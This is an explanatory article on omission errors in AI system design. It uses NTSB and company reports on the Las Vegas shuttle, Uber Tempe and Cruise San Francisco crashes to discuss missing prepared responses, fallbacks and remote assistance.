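# Omission errors in AI system design: when a system has no prepared response to the situation it meets

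## What an omission error is

An omission error occurs when a system fails to do something it should have done, and a commission error occurs when it does something it should not have done. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire makes an omission error, and one that goes off over burnt toast makes a commission error. *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) takes both definitions from the management theorist Russell Ackoff and applies them to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from data.

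A fire alarm may stay silent because its battery is flat, or because its makers never considered the kind of fire that broke out. A narrower description of omission errors covers only the second case. *AI Failures* (Banerjee and Chanda, 2020) first gave this description, writing of a system "unable to draw on a pre-configured recourse" for a situation it encounters in live operation, meaning real use rather than simulation or closed testing. The paper's standard example is a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas that stopped for a reversing truck but did not sound its horn. The paper also includes cases where designers planned for a situation but missed some variation of it. For instance, Apple's Face ID checks that a live person is looking at the phone, and someone defeated that check with glasses and tape.

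In the narrower sense the fault lies in the design. No part has broken, and a repair would only restore the behaviour that failed.

Any claim of omission depends on a view of what the system should have done. Chanda and Banerjee judge a system's behaviour by its design objectives, but they also compare the shuttle with a human driver, who they think would have used the horn. These standards can lead to different conclusions. If the objective was to avoid driving into anything, the shuttle met it by stopping, and fell short only by comparison with the driver. Commission errors also require judgement, but an investigator can examine the action the system took, while for an omission the investigator has to work out what action was missing.

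### From sensing to acting

Engineers often describe an automated system as a sequence of four stages, usually shortened to sense, predict, plan and act. Sensors collect data, and software identifies what is there. The software then predicts what the things around the system will do next. A planner selects an action based on that prediction, and motors, brakes, lights or loudspeakers carry it out.

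For road vehicles there is a more detailed list. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), a vocabulary from an engineering standards body, defines the "dynamic driving task" as all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, leaving out strategic choices such as the destination. Its subtasks are:

- steering
- accelerating and slowing down
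- detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response to them
- executing that response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle conspicuous through lights, signals and gestures.

The 2018 list has no separate entry for prediction, though it is hard to see how a vehicle could prepare a response to a moving truck without it. The list also omits the horn. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of the state's rules, adds sounding the horn to the last subtask. Under that wording, sounding the horn is as much a part of driving as braking, so a vehicle that brakes well but never warns anyone performs only part of the driving task.

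#### Example: a delivery robot at a closed door

In this invented example, a robot carrying a parcel along an office corridor comes to a closed door. Its software correctly classifies the door as closed and predicts that nobody is approaching and the door will stay shut. The planner then compares the four actions available to it: drive on, drive round, wait, or turn back. Driving on would cause a collision, there is no way round, and turning back would abandon the delivery, so the planner selects waiting. The robot stops a metre from the door and is still there an hour later.

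An engineer who tested each stage separately would find nothing wrong. The system lacks an action that would get the door opened, such as ringing the bell or sending the recipient a message. The planner can choose only among the four actions its designers gave it, and none of them does this. Chanda and Banerjee identify such cases by elimination, looking for a gap in the available actions only after ruling out errors in the inputs and in the processing.

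Small changes to the story would change the diagnosis. If the camera had registered the door as open and the robot had driven into it, the result would be a commission error that began in sensing. If the robot had a working message function that nobody had programmed it to use at closed doors, a software change would fix the omission, whereas a robot with no means of contacting anyone would need new equipment. If the designers had considered closed doors and decided that the robot should wait, waiting would be a prepared response, though perhaps a bad one. That robot would look the same from the corridor as one with no prepared response, and an investigator could tell them apart only by checking the design records.

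### What counts as a prepared response

A prepared response is behaviour that designers provided for a kind of situation, either by writing a rule or by training the system.

A hand-written rule joins a condition to an action, such as "if the door is closed and there is a bell, ring the bell". A system has a prepared response if somebody wrote a rule whose condition fits the situation. In principle, a reviewer can check this by reading the code. According to Banerjee and Chanda, when no rule fits or rules contradict each other, the system may take no action, choose at random among the feasible actions, take the first action in its code, or repeat the previous one. They ran no experiment to establish this list, and what happens in a given product depends on how its programmers wrote it. Many programmers add a default rule, such as "otherwise, stop", for everything they have not listed. A default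 guarantees that the system will do something definite, but not that the action will suit the situation.

Developers of a trained system supply many examples instead of writing rules, and an algorithm adjusts the system's numerical settings until its outputs are close to the desired ones. Such a system is prepared for a situation if its training examples covered that kind of situation with a suitable response and, preferably, someone tested the result. Preparation comes in degrees. A robot trained on pictures of brown doors will probably cope with a green door, but may or may not cope with a revolving one. To find omissions, a reviewer has to rely on the training data and tests, because there is no missing line of code to look for.

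Trained systems also differ in what happens where preparation runs out. A neural network, the usual kind of trained system, performs the same arithmetic on whatever input it receives, and numbers always come out at the end. Take a network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of labels. It calculates a score z for each label, and a common last step, called softmax, turns the scores into shares:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

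The shares are all positive and add up to 1, so one label always comes first unless there is a tie. Suppose the robot's network has the labels "open", "closed" and "ajar", and the camera is pointing at a revolving door, which was not in any of the training pictures. If the scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the shares are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the robot treats the door as open. The 0.66 only compares "open" with the other two labels, so it doesn't measure whether any of the three fits.

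Developers can require the robot to stop whenever the largest share is below, say, 0.8. This rule is a prepared response, but it helps only if unfamiliar pictures produce low shares, which the formula does not guarantee.

Language models produce text by a similar calculation, repeated for each word or part of a word. Chanda and Banerjee reproduce an exchange in which a person asked GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, how many eyes various things have. The model correctly answered two for a giraffe, then answered two for the person's foot and one for a blade of grass. GPT-3 is several generations old and its answers are no guide to those of current models, but current models still generate text in this way. A model will reliably answer "A foot has no eyes" or "I don't know" only if its training has made those answers likely.

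A rule-based system with no matching rule and no default may do nothing. A trained system that is equally unprepared can give a confident wrong answer, which looks like a commission error from outside. Chanda and Banerjee treat the GPT-3 answers as an omission because the model lacked relevant information, yet they class image software's labelling of a fox squirrel as a sea lion as a commission error. Anyone who looks only for inaction will therefore miss some omissions.

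### Operating limits, fallback and remote assistance

Designers cannot prepare a response to every situation, so they limit the conditions in which a system is intended to work and provide a fallback for the rest. These stated conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, are the system's operational design domain. For a shuttle, the domain might be one mapped loop, in daylight, at low speed. In its guidance, the University of York asks developers to show that a vehicle operates safely in its intended conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state by handing control to a human driver or entering a minimal risk condition.

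The minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. The California DMV draft describes it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Drafting papers from May on the website GlobalAutoRegs instead use "mitigated risk condition" in the text of the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted those regulations.

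Fallback is what a system does when it has no specific response, such as stopping or asking a person. SAE International defines it more narrowly, as the response to a system failure that affects the driving task or to an exit from the operational design domain. The person using the vehicle may take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, or the automated system may bring it to that condition itself. A level 3 system may need to ask a person to take over, while a level 4 system performs the fallback without one. SAE also notes that a system that can drive cannot necessarily perform the fallback.

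An omission error can occur without either of SAE's two triggers for a fallback, which are a system failure and the vehicle leaving its domain. A truck reversing across an ordinary street on a clear day can fall well inside the stated conditions, with every component of the shuttle working. A fallback built strictly to the definition would not start in that case. To make it start, designers have to give the system a way to detect that it has no suitable response, which is harder than detecting rain or a dead sensor. Even a fallback that does start may not be enough, as the shuttle had already stopped when the truck hit it.

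Remote assistance is advice or confirmation that a person elsewhere gives to a vehicle without steering it. In the California DMV's draft wording from January 2026, a remote assistant may supply information or set the vehicle a revised goal, while a remote driver brakes, steers and accelerates in real time. Under that draft, the assistant's role includes helping a vehicle continue its trip when it "encounters a situation it cannot manage". The state approved its new rules on April 28, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

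If the vehicle has to make the request, it must do so at the right time. According to Banerjee and Chanda, any AI system that asks too readily will annoy its owner, while one that asks too seldom will fail to ask in a critical case. Some designs give the system no way to ask. Chanda and Banerjee cite the Henn-na Hotel in Japan, which opened in 2015 with a robot staff that could not answer guests' questions satisfactorily. They stress that a robot facing a slightly unusual request had no colleague or manager to refer it to.

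### Two other uses of the term

Researchers who study how people work with automated equipment also use the term "omission error", but for a mistake by the person. For example, an operator relies on an alarm, the alarm doesn't sound, and the operator misses a problem that the instruments were displaying all along. The alarm may have stayed silent because of a design omission, if its makers never provided for that kind of problem. One event can then involve both errors, but they need different remedies. The operator needs training or a better display, and the equipment needs a new alarm condition.

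In work on generated text, an omission is a fact that the text should contain but doesn't. For example, a model makes an omission if it summarises a patient's notes and leaves out a penicillin allergy. The opposite error is adding a fact that the notes don't support. Leaving out the allergy doesn't necessarily mean that developers failed to prepare the model for medical notes or allergies, because the model may include allergies in most summaries and miss one occasionally. Error rates for missing facts therefore don't measure how many situations designers left without a response.

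### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on design omissions begins with investigations of accidents in Las Vegas, Tempe and San Francisco, which reconstruct single events in detail. Conceptual analysis comes next, including Chanda and Banerjee's sorting of AI failures under 28 factors. It is followed by fleet records of recalls, stoppages and blocked roads, which cover many vehicles in less detail, and then by statistical methods for estimating how many kinds of situation nobody has met yet. Hazard analysis, the systematic search before release for ways a system could cause harm, and testing follow. Controlled experiments come last. Some measure how well people notice that something is missing, and others measure how well people and general-purpose AI models perform as the fallback.

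## Accident investigations: Las Vegas, Tempe and San Francisco

The Las Vegas collision displaced a fibreglass panel and scuffed a tyre, but nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, still reconstructed it almost second by second to find out how an automated vehicle came to be involved. Four months later, the agency began investigating a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Much of the public evidence about a third accident, in San Francisco in 2023, comes from a recall filing and an investigation that the vehicle's operator paid for.

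### Las Vegas, 8 November 2017

The French company Navya built the shuttle, an electric vehicle with room for 15 people and no steering wheel or pedals. Keolis, a public transport company, ran it on a 0.6-mile downtown loop in a pilot programme with the city and the American Automobile Association. After three weeks of testing, Keolis opened the shuttle to the public on 8 November. Shortly after noon that day, with seven passengers and an attendant on board, it turned onto South 6th Street, where a truck with a refrigerated trailer was backing into an alley. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and the shuttle was on its mapped route.

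The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) gives this sequence:

- At 45 metres from the truck, the shuttle's sensors detected it, and they tracked it from then on.
- At 30 metres, the shuttle began to slow. Its programming told it to stop 3 metres from any obstacle in its path.
- At 3.1 metres, with the shuttle moving at about half a mile an hour, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution.
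- Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre hit the lower left of its front end.

These distances come from Navya's incident report, which the NTSB confirmed using video from the shuttle's cameras and from a separate recorder that Keolis had fitted. The 45-metre figure is hard to reconcile with the brief, which gives the shuttle's lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) a range of 40 metres in ideal conditions. Either way, the shuttle had the truck in view for almost the whole approach.

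Sensing and braking therefore worked. The stopping rule the NTSB describes depends only on distance, so under it the shuttle responds to a truck backing towards it as it would to a parked one. Once the shuttle had stopped, the rule required nothing more, although the gap was still closing. If that gap was about 3 metres at the start, the truck closed it at an average of 0.27 metres a second, far below walking pace.

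During those 11 seconds the attendant and the passengers waved at the truck driver, and the attendant struck the window with his palm. The driver had been delivering in the area for at least 15 years. He told investigators that he had seen the shuttle turn into the street, knew it was automated, and assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. He then looked left, saw a pedestrian in the alley, and waited for the person to move out of the way. When he looked right again, his truck was hitting the shuttle. To find out whether he could have seen it, investigators placed objects of the shuttle's height and width in the crash position and sat in the driver's seat. They could see parts of the stand-in shuttle through the windows and in the right-hand mirrors.

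### Where the horn control was

The attendant needed a hand-held controller to sound the shuttle's horn. The controller also steered the vehicle in manual mode and worked the emergency brake, doors and turn signals. On the day of the collision, the controller was in an enclosed storage space at one end of the passenger compartment, and the attendant did not take it out.

The attendant told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode to move the shuttle, but felt he had very little time. He also said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which matched Keolis's policy. Eleven seconds might have been enough to open a compartment and press a button, but he had no way of knowing he had that long. The emergency button within his reach turned off the motor, applied three types of brake and set the hazard lights flashing, but the NTSB does not list a horn among its effects.

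Outside help would not have changed much. Navya could watch the shuttle from a control centre in Lyon, and the attendant could call the centre with an intercom button. Staff there could technically have driven the shuttle remotely, but network delay made that unsafe and Navya did not do it.

Before the pilot began, Keolis applied to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, for permission to import the shuttle. It told the regulator that trained drivers would always be on board and positioned to take control if needed. Nevada's permit form had a narrower requirement, that the vehicle could alert its operator to take control if the technology failed, and on South 6th Street the technology had not failed in that sense.

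After the collision, Keolis improved the human fallback by telling attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout. The NTSB reports no change to the shuttle's software.

### The dispute over the cause

The city defended the shuttle on the day of the collision. Fortune (2017) quoted a blog post in which officials wrote that the shuttle "did what it was supposed to do", because its sensors registered the truck and it stopped. The police cited the truck driver for backing into a one-way, exit-only alley.

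The NTSB reported in July 2019 that the probable cause was the truck driver's backing into the alley and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away for him to finish. It listed one contributing cause, the attendant not being in a position to take manual control in an emergency. The trade publication Heavy Duty Trucking objected that truck drivers might now have to answer for any "interactions" with driverless vehicles as well as for operating their own trucks.

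Chanda and Banerjee treat the same events as a design problem. They argue that a design with more foresight would have included sounding the horn as the truck approached. They add that with better anticipation of the truck's path, the shuttle would have stopped earlier and left more room.

The NTSB did not name missing horn logic as a cause. Its brief mentions the horn as something the attendant could have used if he had been able to reach the controller easily, but does not address whether the shuttle should have sounded it automatically. The agency did examine the capabilities of the automated driving system in Las Vegas, according to its overview page, *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. But the brief's discussion is about why the truck driver kept backing up, which puts the focus mainly on the driver and on anyone who might have warned him. By regulation, the NTSB also does not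 assign fault or blame.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Half of the NTSB's probable cause is the driver's expectation, and he expected a behaviour that the shuttle didn't have. Chanda and Banerjee quote a press report of his interview in which he said, "I figured the thing was in control." Teaching drivers that the shuttle stops very close to obstacles could remove that mismatch, and so could making the shuttle stop where drivers expect it to. Only the second changes the design, and it would also work for drivers who had never heard of the shuttle.

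The design reading has weaker evidence about what Navya intended. Chanda and Banerjee infer from the shuttle's behaviour that its makers had provided nothing for this situation. Navya's engineers may instead have considered an automatic horn and rejected it, for example because it would sound too often downtown. The NTSB brief does not settle which of these happened. It also does not state outright that the shuttle was silent. Before the crash, the recorder's microphone picked up an "auditory signal" that the NTSB does not identify. It could have been the truck's reversing alarm, which was working when investigators inspected it.

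### Would another response have prevented the collision?

The NTSB does not report simulating other actions the shuttle could have taken, but its measurements are enough to check roughly whether an automatic horn, an earlier stop or backing up would have helped.

**An automatic horn.** A horn rule needs a trigger. Since the shuttle tracked the truck continuously, its software could in principle have divided the remaining gap by the speed at which the gap was closing:

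time to contact = gap ÷ closing speed

If the rule had sounded the horn whenever the shuttle was stationary and the time to contact fell below five seconds, the horn would have started when the truck was about 1.4 metres away, based on the truck's average pace of 0.27 metres a second. A truck moving that slowly can stop almost at once, and the driver described his hearing as good, so the horn would probably have prevented the collision.

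It is unclear how the truck driver would have interpreted a horn. He was watching a pedestrian on the other side of his truck and believed that the shuttle would avoid a collision on its own. A horn might have made him look to the right, or he might have taken it for another driver's impatience and carried on. A simple rule for sounding the horn would also apply to pedestrians walking up to a stopped shuttle, so designers would have to make the system distinguish pedestrians from trucks.

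**An earlier stop.** This change fits the NTSB's probable cause most closely, because the driver was relying on the shuttle to leave him room. It was also physically easy. The braking needed to stop from speed v within distance d is

a = v² ÷ 2d

The shuttle's top permitted speed was 25 kilometres an hour, or 6.9 metres a second. If it had started to brake from that speed 30 metres from the truck and stopped 10 metres away, it would have needed to decelerate at about 1.2 metres per second squared. Keolis's recorder classed braking as hard only at about 4 metres per second squared. At the truck's average speed, the extra 7 metres would have given the truck driver about 25 more seconds to finish or look round.

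The brief does not give the distance the front of the truck still had to swing, so it is unclear whether 10 metres was enough. An earlier stop is also harder to design than to carry out. Keeping 10 metres from every obstacle would leave long gaps in ordinary queues, and to keep that distance only from reversing trucks, the software would have to recognise one and predict where it was going.

**Reversing away.** The shuttle had two symmetrical ends, and either could serve as the front, so the vehicle itself was well suited to reversing. In autonomous mode, however, it could travel only along its mapped path, and the attendant had to steer around any obstruction by hand. To reverse on 8 November, he would have had to fetch the controller, switch to manual mode, release the emergency stop and check the street behind the shuttle, all within 11 seconds. The NTSB does not record whether that street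 was clear. He might have managed it with the controller already in his hand, though experiments on takeover times are better evidence on that than this one event. An automatic reversing function would need its own safeguards for anyone behind the shuttle.

Based on the available measurements, the earlier stop looks the most dependable of these changes and the horn looks the cheapest. The horn relies on the truck driver reacting correctly. For the earlier stop, the software has to recognise what the truck is doing.

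### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The sensors in Las Vegas identified the obstacle correctly, but the software in Tempe repeatedly changed its classification of what it had detected. A Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle was travelling at about 44 miles an hour at night when a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour, and she died at the scene.

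The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It then changed its classifications of her and its predictions of her path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
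| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software used the label to predict how an object would move. It assumed a likely goal for each type of object, such as following the lane, and combined that goal with the object's recorded positions. When the label changed, the software discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. Each new object briefly appeared to be standing still, and if it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" a little longer, the software predicted that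 it would travel along its lane rather than across the road.

The software had a "pedestrian" label but never applied it to her because, according to the NTSB, she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assumed no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but according to the same report it might still predict that they would cross, based on their speed and direction, as long as it continuously classified them as pedestrians. The design therefore had a weak provision for people crossing elsewhere, and that provision depended on the classification that failed here.

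Uber's staff knew that people cross between junctions. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its vehicle operators to watch for jaywalkers. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Uber had therefore trained its operators to act as a backup in this situation, but the software lacked a dependable response to it.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The car was then supposed to delay braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the system checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the second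 began. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would make a car brake violently for no reason.

After that second, if braking within the limits could still prevent a crash, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If such braking could not prevent one, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It was not supposed to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact.

Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little at such a late stage, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. At 5 metres per second cubed, reaching the full 7 metres per second squared takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 remained. On a simple calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that kept to this limit would still have hit her at around 35 miles an hour, even without action suppression. Full permitted braking from the first instant would have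 cut that to under 20.

The operator was meant to fill this gap. Phone records show that she was streaming a television programme, and video shows her looking down from about six seconds before the crash until one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The probable cause was a person's conduct, as in Las Vegas, but here the NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the software's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

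The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber's system switched these off whenever it was driving the car, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

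Uber made several changes before it resumed testing in December 2018. The revised software treated crossing between junctions as a possible goal for a pedestrian and kept an object's history when its label changed. Uber removed action suppression, raised the limit on jerk (how quickly braking can increase) to 20 metres per second cubed, and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash as well as to prevent one. It also worked with Volvo to keep the factory safety systems switched on, and put a second person back in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the changes address this crash, though Uber already knew about the crash when it made them.

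### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in the lane beside a Cruise car. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her too, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) combined several timelines from two reports commissioned by Cruise, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other from the engineering consultancy Exponent. In his reconstruction, the car hit the woman at 18.6 miles an hour and stopped 1.78 seconds later. About a twentieth of a second after that, it started moving again and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

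The movement was a pull-over, which Cruise had designed as a safety measure to take a car out of traffic and into a minimal risk condition after a collision. In the recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Cruise explained that software called the Collision Detection Subsystem detected a collision and chose the response, which in many cases was to pull over and in others was to stay put. Pulling over makes sense after a light scrape, since a stationary car in a live lane may cause another crash, but it is dangerous when someone is under the wheels.

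The choice therefore depended on how the software classified the collision, and it wrongly recorded an impact to the side of the car when the front bumper had hit the woman. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that this error led the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists two further errors from Exponent's report, about where the woman was and where the car was. The car was already in the lane nearest the kerb, so pulling over offered little benefit.

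The car had other evidence that something was badly wrong. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A wheel also began to spin because her body was resisting the car's motion. The software had no prepared response for a trapped person, but it did have one for a slipping wheel. It treated the spinning as a fault in the car's movement and slowed to a stop. This probably kept her from being dragged farther, since the pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet.

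Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car had recent information that it had probably struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her. He thinks it should not have moved again without at least a decision from remote staff. Exponent accepted in its report that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

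The Cruise car also missed chances to respond before it hit her. Nearly five seconds before contact, its predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with the two colliding, but the software did not consider collisions between other road users. When the woman entered its lane, immediate braking would have avoided hitting her, but the car sped up slightly for a fraction of a second. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that crashes caused by others are to be expected on city streets, and that an automated car must respond reasonably to the great majority of them. His point is persuasive for the pull-over, because designers can require a car to stay still when a pedestrian has just disappeared in front of it without foreseeing this exact chain of events.

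Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. The company said in a statement published by Autonomous Vehicle International that it had developed an update to fix the fault and had installed it on its supervised test fleet.

The evidence on San Francisco is less independent than that on the other two accidents. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM. Both commissioned reports also excluded safety engineering from their scope, so Koopman had to draw his engineering lessons from documents written for a different purpose. Cruise acknowledges that California's stated reasons for suspending its driverless permits included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. But the commissioned reports' account of the pull-over is damaging to Cruise, which makes it more credible than a favourable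 one would be.

### The three accidents compared

| | Las Vegas, 2017 | Tempe, 2018 | San Francisco, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system sensed | The truck, from 45 metres until contact | An object in the road for 5.6 seconds, under changing labels | The pedestrian and the Nissan before impact; afterwards a slipping wheel and, briefly, legs |
| Which response was missing | Warning the truck, stopping further back or moving away | Slowing for a person crossing between junctions; braking hard to soften a crash | Staying still when a person might be under the car |
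| Which default ran | Stop 3 metres from the obstacle and wait | Withhold braking for one second, then alert the operator and slow gradually | Pull over out of traffic |
| What the company changed | Attendants keep the controller available | Path prediction and emergency braking; factory safety systems stay on; a second person in the car | The software that chooses a response after a collision |

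Neither stopping nor clearing the road is safe in every situation, so a vehicle needs some way to detect which situation it is in. The shuttle in Las Vegas stood still when moving might have been safer. The Cruise car in San Francisco had nearly the opposite default and moved when it should have stayed where it was. A designer who learned only from Las Vegas might make stopped vehicles get out of the way, which is closer to what the Cruise car did.

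All three companies also had people assigned to step in, but none of them could act in time. The attendant in Las Vegas was alert but had no controls at hand. The operator in Tempe was looking at her phone, although the controls were within reach. In San Francisco, the remote staff saw what had happened only after the car had begun to move. Assigning people as a fallback did not ensure that they had the information, controls and time to intervene.

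### What a single case cannot show

Reports like these can establish that a design gap exists and show in detail how it led to harm, but they cannot show how common such gaps are, partly because of how investigators choose their cases. Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Releases Results of Investigation Into Collision* (2019) quotes Kris Poland, an NTSB official, saying the agency "would normally not investigate a minor collision". It made an exception because of the automation. If another shuttle had stopped too close to a truck whose driver looked round in time to avoid contact, there would be no comparable report.

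Calculating a rate also requires a count of opportunities. The Las Vegas shuttle ran for 1,515 hours during its pilot year, but the NTSB does not say how often it met a reversing truck. Even if this was the only collision of its kind in those hours, a standard calculation for rare events gives a 95% range from about one collision per 270 hours to one per 60,000. The highest rate in that range is more than 200 times the lowest, which is too wide to guide any decision.

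In Tempe, Uber's test fleet had driven the crash route about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, the company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, none of which involved hitting a pedestrian. Operators routinely encountered jaywalkers. Presumably the software sometimes responded correctly, and at other times the operator took over or the pedestrian kept clear. A crash record does not show which of these happened, so a long period without pedestrian collisions was no evidence that the software had a suitable response.

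Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that 100% of 950 units had the defect. This means that every copy of the software would make the same kind of choice in the same circumstances. The percentage does not measure how often those circumstances arise.

Hindsight affects which missing response an investigator sees as the cause. An investigator who knows that the truck kept coming will see the horn as the obvious missing action, but on another day the obvious action might be to let a passenger out or to call the truck's company. Before the event, the horn was one of many responses that designers could have provided, each of which would have added false alarms or complexity. A fair judgement of their foresight would rest on what they knew beforehand, from design records, earlier near misses and any hazard analysis. The evidence on this is stronger for Tempe than for Las Vegas, because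 Uber's training materials show that the company expected jaywalkers before the crash.

The same problem applies to repairs. A simulation that replays one crash can show that a new design would have prevented it, but not what harm the design might cause elsewhere. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop. The car in Tempe was travelling at well over 40, and unnecessary hard braking at that speed is more dangerous to the traffic behind.

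## Sorting failures into omission and commission

Comparing failures as different as those in Las Vegas and San Francisco requires a way to sort them. Other fields used the terms "omission" and "commission" before AI did, and they applied them using standards that AI designers often lack.

### Where the terms came from

Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants were distinguishing omissions from commissions by the 1980s. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) presents a method for estimating how often plant operators make each kind of error. An analyst with a written procedure can list its steps and estimate how often operators skip each one. Listing everything an operator might wrongly do is harder, and the method covers only a few types of wrong action, such as choosing the wrong control from a row of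 similar ones. Dougherty's *Context and human reliability analysis* (1993) still treated errors of diagnosis and decision making as unresolved, and connected them with the "commission error issue".

AI designers have nearly the opposite problem. They can inspect the actions they have given a system, but no written procedure lists every action it will need on a public street.

Computer scientists gave "omission" a narrower meaning. *Instructor's Guide for Distributed Systems* (Coulouris, Dollimore and Kindberg, 1994) reproduces part of a 1991 classification by Flaviu Cristian. In it, an omission failure occurs when a server does not respond to a request, and a response failure occurs when it responds incorrectly, for example with a wrong value. A monitoring program can start a timer when a request is sent and record an omission if no response arrives in time. The shuttle received no request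 to sound its horn, so there was no event to start such a timer.

Ackoff (1994), in *It's a mistake!*, applied the distinction between omission and commission to company decisions. His examples include buying a company that reduces overall performance and failing to buy one that would have added value (quoted in Ing, 2019, *Doing, not-doing; errors of commission, errors of omission*). He noted that one kind of mistake is easier to identify than the other.

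*Why Few Organizations Adopt Systems Thinking*, a 2006 essay in The Systems Thinker, argues that accounts show the cost of a bad purchase but have no entry for a purchase a company never made. AOL's merger with Time Warner led to a $54 billion write-down, but Kodak recorded no such loss for failing to buy Xerox. Where employers punish mistakes, managers are therefore safest doing as little as possible. The essay also claims that omissions usually matter more, but its evidence is a handful of famous companies that missed an opportunity, and it leaves out companies that were right to hold back.

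The essay's remedy is to record every important decision, including decisions not to act. Each record should give the expected effects, the assumptions, the information used, and who decided and how. Such records from Navya would show whether it had rejected an automatic horn.

In 2020, Banerjee and Chanda used omission and commission as two of five categories of AI failure. The other three were misinterpreted input, hardware that performs poorly in some environments, and an inability to make moral judgements. In their 2022 article, they dropped those three and sorted every failure into omission or commission.

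### The 28 factors

Chanda and Banerjee divide an AI system into three stages: input (data and sensors), processing (the logic applied to that input), and output (the actions available to the system). Each stage has its own omission and commission errors, with 14 omission factors and 14 commission factors in total.

| Stage | Omission factors | Commission factors |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 6, including scenarios that designers excluded | 5, including noise that the system does not block |
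| Processing | 4, including failure to resolve an ambiguity | 4, including logic unsuited to the task |
| Output | 4, including no way to consult a person | 5, including modules that interact badly |

An investigator checks the stages in order, ruling out errors in each before moving to the next. Four of the omission factors relate most closely to the lack of a prepared response.

*Excluded scenarios* are an input omission, and the shuttle is the main example.

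*Excluded variations* are also input omissions. A ten-year-old boy unlocked his mother's iPhone X with his own face. This worked when she had registered her face indoors at night, but not when she registered it under different lighting. Apple had designed the phone to reject other people's faces, but had not prepared it for a close relative when the owner's face was registered in poor light.

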